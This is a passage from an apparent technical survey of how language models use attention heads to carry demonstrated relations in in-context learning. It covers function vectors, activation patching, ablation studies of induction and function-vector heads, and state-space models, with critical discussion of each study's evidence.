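The MLPs at the final position also raised the scores of a whole class of answers, without favouring the right one. The right answer scores highest because the subject and the relation both raise its score, as with Italy in the Colosseum example.

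This can be reconciled with the MLP that turns Poland into Warsaw if the MLP promotes capitals in general and earlier components have already boosted the right one. An MLP that raises all capitals alike can't single out Poland's, but the vector in the transfer test was also the same for every country, and it still moved many correct capitals up the ranking. This reading is an inference across different models and may not hold for all of them. Chughtai and colleagues found signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

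### What demonstrations could replace

On the additive account, a model given only the prompt "Egypt →" would raise the scores of "Cairo" and other words connected with Egypt, such as "Nile" or "Arabic", but nothing would favour capitals. With demonstrations in the prompt, heads could attend to "Tokyo" and "Santiago" and raise the scores of capitals in general, much as relation heads do after "has the capital city". Mixed heads could use the demonstrations and the subject together.

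None of these three papers tests this with bare factual pairs. The closest evidence comes from head L8H6 in GPT-2 small, which attended to demonstrated capitals, but the prompt also contained "the capital of". It is also unclear whether the same heads would extract a relation from both words and examples. Demonstrated answers might instead activate other heads whose output has a similar effect on the late MLPs.

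### What a readable word proves

Later layers don't necessarily use a word that can be read from an intermediate state. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that they may overwrite even the top word, and that information the model relies on may not appear among the top words. The MLP in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is an example of the second problem.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used a *tuned lens* to get more reliable readings from early layers. The lens learns a separate correction for each layer so that its readings match the model's final predictions more closely. Even so, in Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top words at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, and the model later replaced about 80% of these. A common word such as "the" at the last arrow is therefore weak evidence of what the model has retrieved for Egypt.

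Gupta and colleagues gave models four demonstrations of multiple-choice questions. The lens showed the letters A to D becoming the top-ranked tokens in the first half of the network, before the model settled on one. To test whether this reading mattered causally, they took the vector at the answer position in a sentiment task and inserted it into a multiple-choice prompt. When they inserted it in early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters. When they inserted it in later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch happened at about the depth the lens had indicated. The experiment suggests that a model can fix the set of possible answers before it chooses among them, but without a zero-shot comparison, it doesn't show how much the demonstrations contributed.

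The depth at which an answer becomes readable also varies between models. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested zero-shot prompts for 12 tasks, including country-capital pairs, in versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. Correct answers became readable only around layers 28–32, near the end of the 32-layer Llama and Mistral models, whereas they became readable at the two-thirds point in the older models. The same lens also fails to read some function vectors that reliably produce correct answers.

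*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) points out that the lens can only display single tokens, so it may miss a name that the model spells with several. The lens also assumes that intermediate vectors use the same directions as the output vocabulary. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), this assumption often holds for the residual stream but may be less accurate for the separate outputs of attention and MLPs, which direct logit attribution decodes.

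Few-shot prompts also make it harder to interpret a head's contribution when it is divided by source token. Chughtai and colleagues warn that this division can mislead in longer prompts, because the model moves information between tokens before a head reads it. In the running example, the vector at "Egypt" may already contain information from the demonstrations. If a head read "capital of" from that position, the method would attribute it to "Egypt", even though it came from the Japan and Chile demonstrations.

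## Finding the heads that carry the demonstrated relation

Direct logit attribution can miss a head that carries the "capital of" relation from the demonstrations to the final arrow, so Todd and colleagues used activation patching to look for such heads. They averaged each head's output over prompts with correct demonstrations, inserted that average into runs with shuffled demonstrations, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

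### Scoring one head at a time

For each task, the researchers collected 100 prompts with ten correct demonstrations and a query, and kept only prompts for which the model ranked the right answer first. They recorded what every head added at the final position and averaged it over the prompts:

āₗⱼᵗ = (1/|Pₜ|) Σ aₗⱼ(p)

Here aₗⱼ(p) is the output of head j in layer ℓ on prompt p, and the sum runs over Pₜ, the set of prompts for task t. The demonstrations and queries differ from prompt to prompt, so anything specific to Egypt or Tokyo should mostly average out. What the prompts share, including the relation, remains.

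The researchers then ran the model on 25 shuffled-label prompts per task. They repeated each run once for every head, replacing that head's output at the final position with its saved average. The *causal indirect effect* (CIE) is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer y, or of its first token if it has several:

CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃) = f(p̃ | aₗⱼ := āₗⱼᵗ)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here, p̃ is the shuffled prompt, f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y, and := marks the replacement.

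Suppose a model receives "Japan → Santiago, Chile → Tokyo, Egypt →" and gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10. After the researchers replace one head's output with its average from correct country-capital prompts, the probability is 0.34. The head's causal indirect effect on this prompt is 0.34 − 0.10 = 0.24. If its effects on two other shuffled country-capital prompts are 0.06 and 0.00, its average for the task is 0.10. (These numbers are invented, and the real prompts had ten demonstrations.)

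The *average indirect effect* (AIE) also averages over tasks:

AIE(aₗⱼ) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|P̃ₜ|) Σ CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃)

T is the set of tasks and P̃ₜ is the set of shuffled prompts for task t. If the invented head's average effect is 0.10 for capitals, 0.04 for currencies and 0.01 for antonyms, its AIE over these three tasks is 0.05. For GPT-J, the researchers used 18 tasks. On each one, the model performed better after ten demonstrations than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

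They then ranked the heads by AIE and selected a set A from the top. The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs:

vₜ = Σ āₗⱼᵗ, summed over the heads in A

Every task uses the same set of heads, A, but has its own averages, so the vectors for capitals and currencies differ only in what those heads add.

### What a high score means

The outputs in a shuffled country-capital prompt are still capitals. A head that signals only "a capital comes next" would therefore produce similar output after correct and shuffled demonstrations, and patching it would probably change little. A high score suggests that a head carries information that depends on the correct pairing, most plausibly the relation. The shuffled prompt is a more specific baseline than a zero-shot prompt, which also lacks the demonstration format.

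But patching a head also removes whatever the false pairs caused it to add, and Yuan and colleagues found that false pairs can themselves harm recall. Some of a head's score could therefore come from removing that harm rather than from adding information about the relation. The function vector may also contain more than the relation, because it includes everything the selected heads add on average. If one of them also signals that the answer should be a capital, the vector will include that signal.

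The method can miss important heads too. It patches one head at a time, so two heads that help only when combined would both score low. It also patches only the final position, so it would miss a head that uses the demonstrations to change the vector at "Egypt", even though changing that vector is one of the two ways a demonstration could affect recall.

Averaging over tasks can hide a specialised head. If a head raised the correct answer's probability by 0.18 for capitals and had no effect on the other 17 tasks, its AIE would be only 0.01. The procedure therefore favours heads that help with many tasks and is less suited to finding any that serve only factual relations.

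### Where the heads are

Todd and colleagues chose ten heads in GPT-J because, for most tasks, the accuracy gained by adding the function vector began to level off at about that number, though some tasks continued to improve with more. For larger models, they used more heads, roughly in proportion to the total in each model.

| Model | Attention heads | Selected heads | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
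| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

In GPT-J, most of the selected heads are in the early-middle layers. The strongest heads in GPT-NeoX are in layers 10–20 of 44, and those in the Llama 2 models are closer to the middle of the network. These positions fit the idea that the heads supply a relation for later layers to use. In GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium, the capital overtook the country only in the later layers, but those are different models from the ones above.

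Single heads have small effects. The highest AIE was about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so on average, patching even the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by only about four or five percentage points. Each head may contribute less in larger models because they have more heads. The selected heads are much more effective together. Adding their summed output restores most of the accuracy that GPT-J loses when the labels are shuffled.

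At the final position, GPT-J's ten heads attend most strongly to the demonstrations' outputs. The researchers show this pattern for country-capital prompts and other tasks. In the running example, the heads would attend from the last arrow mainly to "Tokyo" and "Santiago", much as head L8H6 in GPT-2 small attended to demonstrated capitals.

A head that attends to "Tokyo" may be copying the word, or it may be using information about how Tokyo is related to Japan. The vector at that position may contain this information because the "Tokyo" token comes after "Japan" and can attend to it. Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not what information it takes. Only three of the ten heads also behaved strongly like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

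Todd and colleagues also mapped the scores in GPT-J separately for each task and describe the influential heads as "fairly consistent across tasks". This matters for factual recall because the headline scores average over tasks of very different kinds. Of the 24 tasks in the group from which they selected, nine ask for facts:

- a country's capital or currency
- the country of a landmark or park, and the state of a US national park
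- a person's instrument, occupation or sport
- the company behind a product

The consistency suggests that the same heads pass on both factual relations and rules such as forming a plural, and that their output changes with the task. However, the claim is based on a visual comparison of the maps rather than a count of the top heads the factual tasks share, so a few heads could still matter for capitals but not for plurals.

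### Other ways to choose heads

Patching every head is slow. GPT-J has 448 heads, so testing each one on 25 prompts for each of 18 tasks takes 201,600 patched runs. Two papers from 2026 propose much faster ways to choose heads. Their results are also relevant to whether the heads found by patching are the only ones that can carry a task.

*Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) uses *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This method starts from the model's score for an answer and works backwards through the network, assigning each component a share of the credit. It is similar to calculating gradients during training, but it uses special rules at steps such as normalisation, where ordinary gradients are noisy. It scores every head using one forward and one backward pass.

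They applied it to prompts with written instructions, such as "Predict the country of the capital city", and marked by hand the words that define the task (here, "country"). A head's score is the credit that flows through its attention from the final position to those words:

ρʰ = Σⱼ max(R(Aʰₛⱼ | y), 0)

Here Aʰₛⱼ is the attention weight of head h from the final position s to word j, R is the credit assigned to that weight for the answer y, and the sum is over the marked words. The formula excludes negative credit.

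Relevance propagation was 337 to 803 times as fast as patching on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it processed about 1,300 samples a minute, while patching processed fewer than two. The two methods selected mostly different sets of 20 heads, and the heads they shared were in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B.

When the researchers used one set of heads for all tasks, the heads chosen by relevance propagation gave higher accuracy than those chosen by patching in all three models, by up to 19 percentage points. Translation and capitalisation worked to a meaningful degree only with the relevance propagation heads. But when the researchers chose a separate set for each task, patching did about as well. Patching may therefore have done worse with the shared set mainly because averaging scores over tasks can push specialised heads out of the top 20.

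The two methods also measure different things, so their results could differ even if both were perfectly accurate. Patching measures whether a head's usual output helps when the prompt lacks useful information, while relevance propagation estimates how much the head contributed to an answer through particular words. The comparison doesn't apply directly to "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, Egypt →", because that prompt has no words that define the task. Researchers would have to choose other tokens to trace relevance through, perhaps the two capitals.

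Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average a head's attention between pairs of token types over a large body of text. They use this average, which they call a *mean field*, to predict the head's output. The *mean-field deviation* is the difference between the head's actual and predicted output.

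The deviation arises because a head attends to unusual positions, because the vectors it takes from the attended positions differ from what the same tokens normally provide, or both. In the running example, a head at the final arrow might attend to "Tokyo" much more than usual, and the vector at "Tokyo" might contain information about its pairing with "Japan".

Adler and colleagues found that heads already known for their role in in-context learning tend to have large deviations. They report that function vectors transfer to other prompts about as well when the heads are chosen by deviation as when they are chosen by patching. Once the mean field has been estimated, choosing heads by deviation takes a single forward pass and needs no shuffled prompts.

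A large deviation shows that a head responds to the particular context, but it doesn't show what the response is for. Ranking heads by deviation also picks out heads that track positions or content. For example, a head could deviate strongly on the "Egypt" prompt because it detects the repeated arrows, without helping to identify the relation.

The comparison by Pham and colleagues shows that similar accuracy doesn't imply that two methods found the same heads. Several sets of heads may carry enough information to produce the right answer, much as Hochman and colleagues found several sets of layers that could prepare a subject for recall. A list of top heads is therefore best read as one workable selection rather than a complete list of the heads the model uses.

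### Demonstrations and written instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether models use the same heads for demonstrated tasks as for tasks stated in words. They compared prompts with demonstrations to prompts with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", followed by a query, such as "Egypt".

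They had a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, write many instructions for each of about 50 tasks and used the five that worked best. They then scored the heads much as Todd and colleagues had, but instead of shuffling labels to make the uninformative prompts, they replaced the instruction with random tokens, a fragment of Wikipedia text or an instruction for a different task, matched approximately for length and probability. Six of the tasks involve recalling facts, including capitals, currencies and the companies behind products, so the results mostly concern other skills.

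The two types of prompt shared seven of their top 20 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average in either model, so the overlap is greater than expected by chance, but most of the selected heads differ. The shared heads tend to be in later layers.

The numbers were the same in the instruction-tuned versions of these models. The shared heads' outputs for demonstrations and for instructions were also about as similar as in the original models. In the original models, the heads selected only for instructions were several layers deeper than the demonstration heads, but after instruction tuning they were at nearly the same depth. The researchers infer that instruction tuning adds another way of identifying a task and leaves the demonstration heads largely unchanged.

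The different baselines may explain some of the low overlap. Shuffled demonstrations still show the format and the kind of answer, but random tokens and Wikipedia fragments show neither. A head that signals only that there is a task to perform could therefore score well for instructions and poorly for demonstrations. The cutoff of 20 heads is also somewhat arbitrary, so a head ranked 21st for one type of prompt doesn't count as shared.

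The head sets also differ in how much they help with the other type of prompt. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the right answer rose, on average, when the researchers patched one of the top 20 heads. "Instruct" marks the versions with additional training.

| Model | Demonstration heads, demonstration prompts | Instruction heads, demonstration prompts | Demonstration heads, instruction prompts | Instruction heads, instruction prompts |
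|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

In every model, instruction heads had a larger effect on demonstration prompts than demonstration heads had on instruction prompts. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that models follow instructions using heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

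They also built mixed function vectors, either by summing what the instruction heads add on demonstration prompts or by summing what the demonstration heads add on instruction prompts. The first kind usually gave better results, except in the original models on shuffled prompts. Both kinds did worse than the unmixed vectors. Vectors built from unrelated or low-scoring heads left accuracy at the baseline or below it, so the choice of heads mattered.

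Patching generally has larger effects on demonstration prompts, which makes the asymmetry less clear. Instruction heads had 16–25% of the effect of demonstration heads on demonstration prompts, while demonstration heads had 28–50% of the effect of instruction heads on instruction prompts. By this relative measure, demonstration heads transfer better to the other type of prompt, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

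Davidson and colleagues argue that scale can't explain the result, because the median head in the whole model has a larger effect on instruction prompts. But the median effect is about 0.001 percentage points or less for both types of prompt, so it is weak evidence about the strongest heads. The mixed vectors don't rule out scale either, since they differ both in the heads and in the prompts that supply the outputs. The better-performing mixture may have benefited from a stronger signal in the demonstration prompts.

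The limited overlap is better supported than the asymmetry. It suggests that the relation "capital of" reaches the final position through partly different heads depending on whether the prompt states the relation or demonstrates it. Findings about prompts that state the relation therefore may not hold for bare pairs, even when both lead the model to the same fact.

### In-context heads and parametric heads

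In the running example, a model takes the relation from the prompt and the fact from its weights. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that specialise in one source or the other. They studied *retrieval-augmented answering*, in which a model receives a document with a question. Their questions state the relation in words, so the results apply to demonstrations only by analogy.

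They compared two conditions. In the open-book condition, a document contradicted what the model had learned. A passage might state that Mike Tyson was a firefighter, for example, before a question about what he had worked as. The researchers used relevance propagation to measure how much each head contributed to the answer from the document ("firefighter"). In the closed-book condition, there was no document, and they measured each head's contribution to the correct answer from memory ("boxer"). The difference gives a score for each head:

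Dₕ = E_open[Rₕ(y_cf)] − E_closed[Rₕ(y_gold)]

Rₕ is the positive credit assigned to head h, y_cf is the false answer in the document, y_gold is the true answer, and E is the average over questions. The 100 heads with the highest scores are the *in-context heads*, and the 100 with the lowest are the *parametric heads*. In Llama 3.1 8B, each group makes up about a tenth of all heads. This cut-off is also a choice, and the researchers note that some heads in between don't specialise in either role.

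To check that the groups matter, they removed heads from Llama 3.1 and measured *recall*, a score that allows for long answers. Removing 20 heads from the relevant group lowered recall by 14–64%, depending on the condition and dataset, and removing 100 lowered it by 44–69%. Removing random heads had almost no effect. Heads chosen using one set of questions also mattered for another set.

The two groups of heads weren't fully independent. Removing parametric heads hardly affected answers based on a document, but removing in-context heads made answers from memory noticeably worse. The researchers suggest that some in-context heads interpret the question, which a model must do even without a document. This fits the second step in the account of zero-shot recall, in which the relation reaches the final position.

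Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore divided the in-context heads further, by which words each head's contribution came from. *Task heads* draw on the question and are most prominent in the middle layers, while *retrieval heads* draw on the answer in the document and are most prominent in later layers.

The researchers used short biographies to test what these heads carry. They saved the outputs of 40 task heads for a question about one person, such as where that person was born, and inserted them after another person's biography, which had no question after it. Llama 3.1 then gave the requested information in 94.75% of cases, compared with 18% when they used random heads. The outputs had evidently carried the question from one prompt to the other.

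They saved the parametric heads' outputs from a statement about one person and inserted them while the model processed a question about someone else. Llama 3.1 gave the first person's details in 38.84% of cases, compared with 6.68% when the outputs came from random heads. This shows that the parametric heads can carry information about a person, but not that the heads' weights store it. Earlier MLPs may have added the fact to the vector at the person's name, and the heads may only have extracted it.

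The heads found by Todd and colleagues most resemble task heads, since both appear to determine what later layers do with the subject, but they may not be the same heads. The task heads found with questions failed to produce translations, which required a different set of 15 heads. This seems at odds with the consistency across tasks that Todd and colleagues report in GPT-J, although the studies used different models, prompts and selection methods.

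## What is lost when those heads are removed

A head can have a high average indirect effect even if the model doesn't need it. Patching shows that the head's usual output helps when the demonstrations are shuffled, but when they are correct, other heads may supply the same information. If thirty heads all carry "capital of" to the last arrow, any one of them could help repair a shuffled run, and the model could lose any one of them with little harm. Researchers test which heads a model needs by removing them while keeping the demonstrations correct, then measuring how much accuracy falls.

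### Ways to remove a head

*Zero ablation* sets a head's output to zero, which later layers rarely receive in training, so some of the resulting errors may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with the head's average over a set of prompts, so its effect depends on which prompts are used. An average over country-capital prompts would still encode the "capital of" relation, so the Egypt prompt would lose little. An average over many tasks removes the information specific to capitals but keeps what the tasks share.

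The two methods often agree. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads of Llama 3.1 8B selected for their role in GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with averages. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%, so these tests need a control for the damage that losing any heads may do. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a stricter control, removing as many random heads from each layer as the main test does, so a difference in depth can't explain the result.

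Other components may also compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that, in experiments on factual recall, ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports partial compensation for many heads in later layers when each was removed on its own. To use invented numbers, if a head directly adds 2 points to the score of "Cairo" but removing it lowers the score by only 1.5, later components have made up the other half point. Removing heads in groups reduces this problem because it also removes the likely substitutes.

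### Induction heads as the earlier explanation

Olsson and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads drive in-context learning. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), the initial evidence came from small models with one to three layers and no MLPs. Induction heads appeared in training at the same time as in-context learning improved, and removing these heads impaired in-context learning.

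Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the *token-loss difference*. It shows whether a model uses earlier text, but that text needn't contain any demonstrations.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova tested few-shot tasks directly in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. Removing even a few induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, which left it close to random. On language tasks, few-shot performance fell almost to the zero-shot level.

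Copying can't answer the Egypt prompt, but an induction head could still help indirectly. For instance, it could match the final arrow with the earlier ones and so locate the demonstrated answers.

### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models: seven from the Pythia series, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. The smallest has 70 million parameters.

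To score induction, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head's score is

S = Σᵢ w(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

where w is the attention weight from the second copy of token i to the token after the first copy. They divided this by the head's total attention, which gives a value between 0 and 1, and averaged it over 1,000 sequences. The function-vector score is the average indirect effect. For the ablation tests, they calculated it on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

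In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector scores. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, the top function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove some heads that carry the task, and a researcher could attribute the damage to the wrong mechanism.

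Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation to remove between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, which is 10 to 205 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B. When they chose heads by score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more after they removed function-vector heads than after they removed induction heads. The two effects converged as they removed more heads, probably because the two sets overlapped more.

They then removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and removed function-vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Zero ablation gave the same pattern.

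The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, but the gap between them widened in larger models. Function-vector scores, however, were highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B and very low in Llama 2 7B, so larger models don't simply have stronger individual heads. Most of the evidence comes from one family of models, and the largest model tested is small by current standards.

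The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern. In models above 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The earlier and newer work therefore disagree partly because they measured different abilities. Copying names and phrases from earlier in a document helps a model predict its 500th token, but copying can't supply the answer to the Egypt prompt because the word "Cairo" doesn't appear there.

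The selection method gives function-vector heads an advantage in this comparison. The researchers chose them because patching them improved answers on few-shot tasks, and then tested few-shot accuracy. They chose induction heads by their attention to random tokens, which doesn't involve answers. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The result also doesn't show what happens on Crosbie and Shutova's abstract patterns, where matching and copying may be most of the task.

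In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations on three transformers based on a 3-billion-parameter design. One was a standard model, another started training with four layers and grew to 36 by copying them, and the third applied a block of eight layers twice. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, while the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. However, removing larger shares of the induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. The importance of induction heads therefore depends on how a model is built and trained as well as on its size.

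### Factual tasks and the missing comparison

The main result is an average over 19 tasks, and only a minority of them require factual recall. The version of the test that Kapl and colleagues used has four such tasks: naming the state a US national park is in, the country a park is in, a person's occupation and the instrument a person plays. The other tasks include translation, capitalising letters and classifying news. The average could therefore fall a long way even if removing the heads had no effect on factual recall.

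Lower accuracy on factual tasks could also mean either that the model no longer infers "capital of" from the demonstrations or that it can no longer retrieve Cairo. Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference can't distinguish these cases. One way to check is to remove the heads and then ask for the capital of Egypt in words. If the model still answers correctly, it has kept the fact and lost only the ability to infer the relation from the demonstrations.

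In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), the demonstrations follow off-by-one addition, as in "1 + 1 = 3". After 16 demonstrations, the model followed this rule on 86% of queries. With six heads ablated, it gave the ordinary sum on every query, so general damage can't explain the change. It had lost only the extra step it had learned from the demonstrations. None of the six were function-vector heads, so a ranking by average indirect effect can miss heads that carry a demonstrated rule.

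A model also needs heads that apply the rule. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this in Gemma 2 2B with abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Adding a saved function vector to prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Accuracy fell to 13% when the researchers also removed nine heads that retrieve the answer, but only to 65% when they instead removed seven heads that normally help supply the rule. On a second pattern, ABB, removing those seven made no difference. The vector could therefore largely replace the heads that supply the rule, but not the ones that use it. In the Egypt prompt, the heads that extract the capital from the country's vector would correspond to the retrieving heads.

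### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt scored the two kinds of head at eight training checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared, and it also continued to rise.

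Many of the heads that ended up with high function-vector scores started as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were as high as those of heads that remained induction heads, but then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

One of the two proposed explanations is that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a better one develop, and that a head loses the first as it acquires the second. This fits the order of events and the slightly deeper position of function-vector heads in the network, but it doesn't explain why some of these heads never had a high induction score.

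The second explanation is that a function-vector head combines induction with something else, and its induction score falls only because its attention now serves several purposes. Yin and Steinhardt think this less likely, because removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy when they kept the top 2% of heads by induction score. But the heads they removed could still have ranked above 90% of all heads on induction, so the result doesn't rule out this explanation.

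The absence of changes in the opposite direction is weaker evidence than it seems. Induction scores rose about 15,000 steps before function-vector scores did, so a head could hardly have changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. The function-vector score may also stay low after a head has taken on its role, because a model early in training may be unable to produce the right answer even when the head supplies the task. Yin and Steinhardt suggest, as future work, suppressing induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads depend on them to develop.

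Kapl and colleagues also found that function-vector heads emerged later than induction heads. Their grown model finished with lower function-vector scores than the standard model but better few-shot performance, so the strength of these heads alone doesn't predict how well a model learns from demonstrations.

### Heads that push against the correct answer

Some heads that respond to the demonstrations make the correct answer less likely. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) calls these heads *cancellers* and the heads that support the answer *writers*.

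The main experiments used three Pythia models and two tasks with invented rules. Each prompt gives four pairs of numbers labelled A or B, and the model must label a fifth. In the *hierarchical* task, the rule might be that A means a sum above 7. In the *modular* task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by a certain number. Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the demonstrated labels, then changed the rule while keeping the fifth pair fixed to see which way each head shifted the answer. This gave 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six combinations of task and model, counting a head twice if it qualified on both tasks.

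The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new prompts per row, using zero ablation.

| Task and model | Intact | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6 | 49.4 | 61.4 | 57.6 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6 | 41.6 | 60.0 | 45.6 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8 | 53.6 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| Modular, 410M | 55.6 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
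| Modular, 1B | 54.6 | 31.2 | 58.2 | 38.6 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 50.4 |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in every row. Wang also measured how strongly the models favoured the correct letter, as a difference in log-probability. In the first row, this difference fell by 0.25 without the writers, rose by 0.29 without the cancellers, and didn't change when both were removed. Someone who only removed both groups together would have concluded that these 14 heads hardly affected the answer.

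The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret, because the models were poor at both tasks. If Wang drew the number pairs uniformly and each letter kept its meaning, always giving the more common letter would have been right about 61% of the time on the hierarchical task and 71% on the modular one. No intact model did better than that. Removing heads might therefore have raised accuracy by making the model choose the common letter more often. Removing the *writers* by mean ablation raised accuracy on the modular task in all three models, which adds to this doubt. The effects on log-probability are more consistent, as they had the same direction under both kinds of ablation and on five further random splits of the prompts.

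Ranking heads by the size of their effect hides this division. For each of the three models, Wang listed the 20 heads whose removal changed the result most, in either direction. On the hierarchical task, the three lists together contained 1 of the 27 writers and 9 of the 14 cancellers. On the modular task, they contained 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers.

A head's role can also change with the task. The clearest example is L11.H4, head 4 in layer 11 of Pythia 410M (counting from zero). Of all the cancellers in that model, it made the largest negative contribution to the correct letter's score on both rule tasks, and almost all of this effect came from what it read at the demonstrated labels. Wang kept its attention weights fixed and shuffled the information it took from each position, which removed 82% of its negative contribution on the hierarchical task and 52% on the modular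 one, so the effect depended on the content of the prompt. However, L11.H4 helped on antonyms, where removing it lowered the correct answer's score by 0.069. Removing it had almost no effect on country-capital prompts.

Removing the cancellers as a group raised the correct capital's score by 0.14 or 0.23, depending on which rule task Wang had used to select them. On antonyms, removing the hierarchical group lowered the correct answer's score by 1.56.

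A function vector sums the outputs of the same set of heads for every task, so it can include heads that lower the score of the correct answer on some tasks. Suppose the task is naming capitals, and three heads in the set change the score of "Cairo" by 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3 (the numbers are invented). Together they raise the score by 0.6, but without the third head they would raise it by 0.9. The third head might be in the set because it helps with antonyms, and a set chosen separately for capitals could leave it out.

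Wang's experiments don't show that Todd and colleagues' vectors contain such heads. Todd and colleagues ranked heads by a signed effect, so a head that usually lowers the probability of the right answer would rank near the bottom, but one that helps on most tasks and hurts on a few could still be selected. Wang chose heads by a different method and doesn't establish how much the two selections overlap.

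### State-space and hybrid models

A *state-space model* carries forward a state of fixed size, which it updates at every token, instead of using attention heads to retrieve information from earlier tokens. Anything it keeps from "Japan → Tokyo" must therefore be in that state when it reaches the final arrow. *Hybrid models* combine this mechanism with attention. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for function-vector heads in two transformers, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba2) and two hybrids (Hymba and Zamba2), each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each state-space head as if it were an attention head.

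They then tested the top heads by adding the heads' average outputs to zero-shot prompts and, separately, by mean ablation. In both hybrids, most of these heads were in the attention layers. Adding the attention heads' outputs improved performance considerably, while adding only the state-space outputs helped little. Hymba still did best when both sets of outputs were added.

In Mamba2, unlike in the other models, adding the top heads' outputs hardly helped, yet removing those heads did about as much harm. Mamba2 evidently uses these heads, but their average outputs don't seem to convey the task. Wang and colleagues suggest that each of its many small heads may have too few dimensions to represent a task. The Mamba2 result also shows that ablation alone can't identify a function-vector head, because a model may need a head for some reason other than conveying the task.

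The architectures aren't fully comparable. The original Mamba has no separate heads within a layer, so Wang and colleagues treated each layer as a single head, and removing a layer takes away far more than removing an attention head does. The control for Hymba was also imperfect, because removing its supposedly unimportant heads did more harm than removing the top heads in its state-space part.

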